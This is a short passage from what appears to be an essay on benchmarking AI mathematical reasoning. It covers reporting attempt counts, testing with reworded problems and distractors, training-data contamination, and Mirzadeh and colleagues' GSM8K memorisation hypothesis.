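These proofs show that a system can solve particular problems, but they don't measure how reliably it does so. A test split estimates how often a system solves problems of a certain kind. Solving 5% of the open problems it attempted would be extraordinary for a system, but one that processed only 5% of invoices correctly would be useless for bookkeeping. A list of solved problems can be compared with other scores only if it includes how many problems the system tried and how many attempts it made.

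Open problems also don't test the third and fourth claims, because they usually come in standard mathematical language, without a scrambled layout or an irrelevant remark. A builder could reword a solved problem or add such a remark and run the system again. But once the proof is published, later models may have trained on it, so the test would have to use the original system or problems that are still open.

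Each result is also evidence only about the system that produced it. A proof that another system found in 2026 doesn't show whether Gemma2-9b had memorised GSM8K problems in 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues presented their conclusion as a hypothesis about the language models of the time. The evidence for judging it comes from tests with renumbered problems and distractors, and much of that evidence has other explanations.
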